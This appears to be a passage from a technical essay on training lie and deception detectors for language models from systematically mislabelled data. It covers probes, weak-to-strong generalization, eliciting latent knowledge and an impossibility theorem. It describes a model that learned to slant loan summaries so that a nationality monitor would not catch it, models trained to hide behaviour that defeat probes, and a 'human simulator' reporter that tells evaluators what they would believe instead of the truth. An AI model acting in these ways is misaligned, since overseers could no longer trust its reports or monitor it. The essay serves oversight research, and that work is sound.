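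A linear detector may never learn the correct boundary. Suppose that each response is a random point on a circle, with features x₁ and x₂, and is deceptive when x₁ is positive. The labeller makes no mistakes where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and gets 40% of the labels wrong where the signs differ. The error rate is below one half everywhere, so the line x₁ = 0 is the best classifier for both the recorded labels and the true ones. A mean-difference classifier doesn't find this line, because the reliable labels have more influence on its direction, which becomes (0.6, 0.4) instead of (1, 0). Its boundary is about 34 degrees off and misclassifies 19% of responses, however many labels the researcher collects. A soft-margin classifier with a very small C learns the same direction and has the same fault.

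Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise*, prove that averaging and ordinary hinge-loss training can both fail in this way, even when the inputs are spread evenly over a ball and every error rate is below one half. They instead train repeatedly on the examples in an ever narrower band around the current boundary. This provably approaches the best linear classifier, but the theorem requires every local error rate to be below about one in 550,000. Diochnos describes a later algorithm by Ilias Diakonikolas and others that works for any distribution of inputs. Its error on the noisy labels is guaranteed only to be at most slightly above the highest local error rate, so if labellers get 40% of one rare kind of response wrong, the guarantee for the whole dataset is about 40%.

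Even random label flips can put a linear method's boundary in the wrong place. Linear discriminant analysis fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and places the boundary between them. Cannings and colleagues show that if the classes are unequal in size, random flips almost always leave this boundary parallel to the best one but in the wrong place. In one of their examples, a tenth of the data are positive and 30% of the labels are flipped. By their formula, the method's error with unlimited data is 8.6%, compared with 7.0% for the best classifier, but it misses 84% of the positives instead of 54%. A researcher with some correct labels could fix this by moving the threshold, but that would not help in the circle example, where the boundary's direction is wrong.

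### Lie detectors that learn the setting

Lie detection is a good place to look for systematic labelling errors because its labels usually come from rules. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 responses from eight families of language models in 12 settings. In a typical setting, they asked a model a question neutrally to record its belief, asked it again under pressure, and looked for a contradiction between the two answers.

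The researchers' original labels came from simple signals, such as whether a model's answer moved towards the user's opinion after a hint. But models sometimes change their answers at random, and the rule counted every random change in the user's direction as a lie. The researchers then had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, and it changed about 25% of them. It changed 46% in the self-sycophancy setting, which tests whether a model judges a statement differently when the statement appears to be its own. GPT-5 often decided that these cases were not lies, so more than half of the "lie" labels in that setting may have been wrong.

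The researchers trained their detectors on the revised labels, so the error rate in the training data is not 25%. The remaining rate is unknown, but GPT-5 agreed with one human annotator on 53 of 65 examples (82%), which gives a rough idea. The review instructions were also broad, which recalls the two-feature example. They told GPT-5 to ignore intent and to count evasion, exaggeration and omission as lying, along with direct falsehood. A detector that learned to flag evasive answers would often be correct under those instructions, but wrong for someone who wanted to know whether a model had said something it believed to be false.

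Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models, rather than training probes, to read a transcript and answer whether the assistant had lied, using about 5,000 examples per data split. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the rest. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on types included in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning. Training on more types of lie did not help. A detector trained on models denying that they could handle ASCII art also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Superficial similarity predicted success better than the researchers' categories of lie did.

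The 0.95 was measured against test labels produced the same way as the training labels. It shows that a detector can predict the labels from the text, which would also be true if the labels followed the wrong rule.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure, only some of which concern the labels. First, a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. For example, it may pick an option because a star marks it, then give an unrelated justification, unaware that the star affected its choice. The label then refers to something that the detector, which shares most of its weights with that model, has no access to either. Second, some recorded lies may have been reflexes, such as an unsure model agreeing with whoever spoke last, so the detector learned to recognise agreement. Third, a role-play prompt may change what a model believes, so that its statement was not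 a lie and the detector learned to recognise the change of context.

Poor transfer can also occur when every label is right. In the document benchmark, codes stamped on the pages during litigation are enough to classify documents with 69% accuracy, and a leading model loses 11 points when the codes are removed. Any cue that happens to correlate with correct labels in the training set can mislead a detector on other data. This explanation fits the lie-detector results as well as label errors do, and the experiments do not distinguish between the two.

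A widely used method for training lie-detection probes gives a model the same factual statement under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive, and trains the probe to tell which instruction the model received. Each label correctly identifies the instruction but may be wrong about whether the model is lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that such probes did not consistently rank a model's actual lies above its truthful statements in a game. In a control experiment, the probes still separated the two instructions when the responses stated nothing that could be true or false. A probe can therefore have a high AUC on the training task without detecting lies at all.

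### Can anyone label deception correctly?

Smith and colleagues argue that the "deceptive" labels in current datasets may be wrong for whole groups of examples. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something, and they give three reasons why an example labelled "deceptive" may not qualify.

The behaviour may be a reflex, in the way that a stick insect deceives birds without planning to. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or a habit that training had reinforced, and the summaries would look the same either way.

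Role-play is another. The secret service agent described earlier comes from a benchmark called MASK. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. Telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought it back to its usual identity. A model that treats a scene as fiction may not intend to deceive anyone.

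The last reason is that a prompt may change the model's beliefs. Gemini was much harder to persuade to drop the claim that it was Qwen, and the models that Smith and colleagues tested generally found such prompts far more plausible than those in MASK. Comparing what a model says in two contexts shows a lie only if its belief stayed the same.

Each of these would produce systematic errors, because the doubtful examples share features that a probe can pick up, such as stage directions or an assigned persona. If most of the "deceptive" examples with a persona are really honest fiction, more than half of the persona prompts are mislabelled, and a probe will learn to flag personas. von Klinski and colleagues found that eight published linear probes for lies and deception differed most in what their training sets contained, and that this affected how well each probe separated lying from unrelated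 concepts.

Many of the more hopeful researchers would drop strategic deception as the target and label only whether a model asserts something it believes to be false. For plain facts, a researcher can estimate a model's belief by asking the question in many neutral ways, without deciding what the model intended. Smith and colleagues agree that this makes examples easier to collect, but they point out that a trained reflex, a fictional scene or a changed belief can make these labels wrong too.

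In experiments that checked models' beliefs, Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that had lied because of a prompt. Encouragingly, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. But the three that did not read the model's written reasoning did much worse on 13 models trained to hide something, where their median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause of the drop for the researchers' own probe. It still worked when a prompt produced the same kind of hidden behaviour and failed only when training produced it, so the training itself seems to have changed what the probe relied on.

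Another option is to use a different detector for each type of deception instead of one universal detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) varied the pair of instructions used to train probes and tested the probes on ten deception datasets. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the set of facts in the training statements. The usual pair gave an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Matching a probe to each type of deception raised the average to 0.797. On one MASK dataset, the usual probe had an AUC of 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers above lies. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697 on the same dataset.

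The 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing its test results. They also report experiments on artificial data in which probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception often beat the usual general-purpose one. Someone who knows which kind of lie matters can therefore probably do better by choosing a probe for it. This reduces the labelling problem but does not remove it, since a narrow definition leaves fewer kinds of example for a rule to mislabel.

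Cooney and colleagues also distinguish two hopes for detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, which they consider out of reach for current methods. The weak hope is that a detector could be one tool among several in an investigation. A detector that responds to something merely correlated with lying could still be useful in this way, because investigators would check its alarms against other evidence. In the two-feature example, a detector with a true AUC of 0.875 would be quite good for this, provided its users knew that it also flagged honest but evasive statements.

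Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple or imperfect examples may generalise to strategic deception, as has happened in other areas of machine learning. But they object that nobody can currently test whether these detectors do, because the test would need the trustworthy labels that the training set lacks.

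## Can a detector learn the truth from systematically wrong labels?

Labels alone cannot reveal a systematic error, but a probe is also trained on the activations of a network that has already learned a great deal about the world. Suppose those activations differ sharply between true and false statements, and hardly vary with whatever misleads the labeller. A classifier trained with a penalty on the length of w can then fit most of the labels with a short w that separates true statements from false ones. Fitting the mistakes too would take a much longer w, so training may leave them unfitted.

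A variant of the example with evasive responses shows how this could work. Fifty responses are deceptive and fifty honest, and ten in each class sound evasive. The labeller marks the ten honest, evasive ones as deceptive. Deception moves the activations by one unit either way along one feature, and evasiveness moves them by s units along another. For any C above 1/60, until training fits the mistake completely, a soft margin gives the ten mislabelled responses a score of

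−1 + 40·C·s².

The detector classifies them correctly while this score is negative. At C = 0.02, the score is negative for s up to 1.1, so the detector does not reproduce the mistake even if evasiveness is as prominent as deception. At C = 1, s has to be below 0.16. With ten times as many responses in the same proportions, the 40 becomes 400 and the limit at C = 1 falls to 0.05, so extra data makes the detector reproduce more of the mistake unless C shrinks in proportion. Validating on held-out labels from the same labeller would also favour the larger C.

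Whether a detector can learn the truth from systematically wrong labels therefore depends on whether the truth is prominent in the activations even where the labels are wrong, whether the mistakes are rare or only faintly represented, and whether training stops before the detector fits every label.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means finding out what a model knows even when nobody can trust its answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes can do this. They fine-tuned eight open language models on each of 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only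 if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 21 + 34 = 65 and rejects 55. In a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, his answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never".

The researchers then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts, with correct labels, and tested them on Bob's prompts. They report the share of a gap that each probe recovered:

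share recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct labels and tested on Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained on Bob's labels and tested on Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. In a harder test, the researchers trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

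The averages combine very different results across tasks. In the harder test, the best method recovered 92% of the gap on the sentiment of product reviews but only 40% on science questions and 49% on subtraction. This method processed each question twice, once with each possible answer attached. Probes that processed the question once did slightly worse, and among them the mean-difference classifier (69%) did as well as logistic regression (68%).

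These probes had correct labels for part of the data, whereas the floor probes were trained on wrong ones. The floor AUC of 0.53 is barely better than chance, and on a dataset about squaring numbers it was 0.26, so the probe tended to rank false equations above true ones. The floor probes read the last layer, where fine-tuning most directly influences the answer. A further experiment used the layers that had worked best for the other probes. Probes trained there on Bob's labels and then applied to Alice's prompts did not follow the model's output, which was now correct, so they had apparently learned Bob's rule.

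The activations still contained the truth, since a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts recovered 98% of the gap. The obstacle was the labels, and a researcher who has only Bob's labels has no way to train the probe to find the truth instead.

Even with correct labels, a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either the correct answer or the model's upcoming output, because the two are the same on those prompts. Probes on middle layers mostly learned the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes learned to predict the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe got at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance on trusted data. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, but it comes from models whose fine-tuning kept the correct answer useful on Alice's prompts. A model trained only to match a mistaken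 labeller's answers may be less likely to compute the correct answer at all.

### Strong students of weak teachers

The best-known case of a model becoming more accurate than its training labels comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The large model was almost always more accurate than the small one.

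They measured how much of the gap the student closed between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. Mallen and colleagues later adapted this formula. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost none of it. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students typically recovered about 10%.

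Students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the teachers' errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required correct labels. A modified loss that rewards the student for keeping to its own confident predictions raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student.

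Burns and colleagues' experiments with linear probes show most clearly why a student copies some of its teacher's errors and not others. These experiments are also the closest to the problem of a detector. The researchers took activations for a set of science questions and trained a weak teacher on only the first k features. The student, trained on the teacher's labels, had all the features, so it could reproduce the teacher exactly, and it did hardly better than the teacher. When the researchers replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random errors to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features, the student removed the random errors but kept the teacher's, and ended up close to the teacher's accuracy.

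In an even simpler test, the researchers made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak teacher's opinion. The recovered share fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to 4.6% with the modified loss.

Deception labels that come from rules, prompts or judge models often correlate with visible features of the text, which the activations probably represent well. These labels are therefore more like the copyable teacher than the small language model. Burns and colleagues warn of a similar problem with human supervisors, because future models may be very good at predicting what people will say.

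### What newer theory says about copying

Theorists now mostly agree that a student removes the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot represent. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) works this out for linear regression with many features. The student can filter out the teacher's variance, the part of its error that comes from noise. But whatever the teacher cannot represent limits how well the student can do, and a student trained to match the teacher discards knowledge it could otherwise have used.

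Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, prove a similar limit for a teacher with a consistent bias. If the student fits the teacher's labels, it keeps the bias. Pulling the student back towards its state before training reduces that bias but brings in the student's own, so no mixture of the two reaches the truth. They suggest showing the student a few of the teacher's labels as examples and having it rewrite the labels before training on them. In their theory, this works only if the student can already produce the right answer.

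The size of the possible gain depends on the model. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that in certain two-layer networks the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, and they identify conditions under which there is no improvement. Other theories attribute the gain to the student's larger capacity, a heavier penalty on its weights, or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a mechanism that needs none of these. With a limited number of examples, a student of the same size as its teacher cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. The same limit applies to a probe trained on a hundred responses, because its w is a weighted sum of a hundred activation vectors. But the two-feature examples show that a hundred vectors can be enough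 to learn one simple mistake.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, trained good image classifiers on labels of low accuracy. Their condition is, roughly, that the true class usually ranks among a label's top candidates and that no particular wrong class appears there too often. The result is less hopeful for detectors, because a detector has only one wrong answer for each input, so its errors cannot scatter over many wrong answers as they can when there are many classes.

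### A detector that predicts the labeller

A detector may instead learn what the labeller would say, not the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, answers questions about what is going on. People train the reporter on scenes they can judge for themselves.

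Two reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts the model's internal information about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answer until somebody tampers with the camera in a way that people cannot see. Then the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

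If the people who label the scenes ever make a mistake, the simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake. If they never do, the two reporters tie, and training could find either one. A preference for simple reporters might not help, because predicting a person's conclusion can be simpler than translating an unfamiliar model of the world. A better preference is also hard to design. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the simulator uses that state as a random seed to pick among the answers a person might give.

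A linear probe is much less capable than the reporter in this story. It cannot reason step by step about a labeller, so it can predict the labeller's verdicts only if the network has already computed them or a cue that correlates with them. The probe therefore cannot be an elaborate simulator of the labeller, but it can still learn a simple cue such as evasiveness, which is enough to spoil a detector.

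Christiano and colleagues consider wrong labels the lesser problem. They argue that if training would favour the translator when the labels are perfect, it should also tolerate a small number of errors. Their rule of thumb is that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be safe. No audited safety dataset could come close to that rate, though their reporter has to generalise to situations that nobody can check.

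### The impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe an agent that answers questions and an evaluator that rewards the answers it believes to be correct. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable. A robustly capable agent earns the highest possible reward in every situation under consideration.

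The first result covers an evaluator whose mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn. When the evaluator is mistaken, the wrong answer earns the reward, so a robustly capable agent, which always earns the most reward it can, must give the wrong answer. Every such agent is therefore a simulator, because it reproduces the evaluator's judgements even when they are wrong.

The second result, the impossibility theorem, covers an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. The argument has three steps:

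1. During training, the honest agent and the simulator give the same answers, so they earn the same rewards.
2. A training method that looks only at how well an agent does in training has no reason to prefer one to the other.
3. It may therefore produce the simulator, which will be wrong wherever the evaluator would be.

The theorem establishes only a possibility and gives no probability, so a method that usually produced honest agents would be consistent with it. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, so the theorem does not cover the translation problem that worried Christiano and colleagues most.

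The theorem concerns training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues leave methods that look inside a model to future work. Training a probe on activations does not meet the condition in step 2. Soft-margin training favours a short w, and the researcher chooses the layer, so two probes that fit the labels equally well are not equally likely to result. But a probe is still trained on a labeller's verdicts, and a short w favours whatever is prominent in the activations, which could be the truth or the model's own output. The experiments with Alice and Bob found both, depending on the layer. The theorem therefore does not rule out a reliable probe, but training on activations does not guarantee one.

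The first result applies more directly. A probe that can represent the labeller's mistake will copy it unless a constraint keeps it from fitting the wrong labels, as in the example with C = 0.02. The researcher needs other evidence to know that the constraint has worked.

### A small trusted set

The most useful evidence is a set of labels that the researcher trusts, and Burns and colleagues found that it can be combined with bad labels. On a group of language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels was right 72% of the time, and a model fine-tuned on correct labels was right 82% of the time. When they first fine-tuned the model on a weak teacher's labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, accuracy was 78%. Fine-tuning on the weak labels had made the truth easier to read from the activations, even though some of those labels were wrong. Burns and colleagues do not report how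 few correct labels would have been enough. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so this method is better suited to a detector that is a separate model reading transcripts than to a probe on the system under observation.

Researchers can also use a trusted set to choose between candidate detectors, and they need few labels if they label only responses on which the detectors disagree. In the example with ten mislabelled responses and s = 1, the probes trained at C = 0.02 and C = 1 disagree only about the honest, evasive responses, which are a tenth of the total. Carefully labelling ten of these would show that the C = 0.02 probe is right every time. A researcher who labelled responses at random would need to label about a hundred to find ten such cases.

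Trusted labels can also be added to the training set with extra weight. In the same example, two correctly labelled honest but evasive responses, each counted six times, outweigh the ten wrong labels and restore the right boundary. This works only if the trusted set includes the kind of case the labeller gets wrong, not just typical, easy responses. That is another reason to look for cases where detectors disagree.

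Christiano and colleagues suggest using influence functions to find the damaging labels. If a researcher has some situations in which the honest detector and the simulator give different answers, influence functions can estimate which training examples push the detector towards the simulator. The researcher can then recheck or remove those labels. Christiano and colleagues did not test this method.

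### Labellers with different mistakes

A majority vote among several labelling procedures can correct a systematic error that only a minority of them make. Suppose one procedure always mislabels honest but evasive responses, a second always mislabels sincere mistakes about history, and a third always mislabels fiction. If the three kinds do not overlap, two of the three procedures label each of these responses correctly, so the vote does too. If all three are versions of the same judge model, they probably share their mistakes, and the vote corrects few of them.

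The difference between the procedures matters more than their accuracy. Mallen and colleagues make the same point about probes, which can be useful even when they are no more accurate than the model's answers or human labels, as long as they make different errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that the correlations between weak teachers' errors are not enough to determine how to weight the teachers, because a student inherits only the errors that it can represent. Weighting teachers by their raw errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting. It is safer to train a detector on each mixture of labels and compare the detectors on trusted data than to compare the labellers.

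Researchers can also tell the model where each label came from. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models trained with faulty feedback. In one experiment, a model checked simple sums, and the reward partly favoured agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong. Each prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the researchers described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a setting the model had never seen. The model accepted wrong sums 22% of the time, against 48% without the descriptions. The result was unstable, and three of the nine training runs showed no real benefit.

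In their other experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles and described the slant in each prompt. When then asked for unbiased writing, the model gave even-handed answers 65% of the time, compared with 50% after ordinary training on the same articles. It had scored 82% before training on the articles, so the method prevented only part of the drop. A linear probe cannot use such descriptions in the same way. Adding the label's source as one more feature would only shift the probe's threshold. To learn that one labeller misjudges evasiveness and another does not, the probe would need a separate w for each source.

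### Training on cases that can be checked

The last option is to train only on cases with reliable labels and hope the detector generalizes to harder ones. For lie detection, those are plain facts on which a model's belief is easy to establish. The evidence is mixed. The probes trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 75% of the gap on Bob's hard ones, the best result for this approach. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, adding harder training examples generally helped, though large models trained on easy examples often did well.

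Such a detector may fail on unfamiliar cases, so it helps to know when a case is unfamiliar. Mallen and colleagues built an alarm for this from the same probes. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the scores that probes at every layer gave to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new example lay from its centre. Without any examples of wrong behaviour, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of about 0.95. The alarm detects when the model is processing a question unusually, not when its answer is false. Its threshold is also hard to choose, because a truthful answer to a question much harder than the trusted ones may look unusual too.
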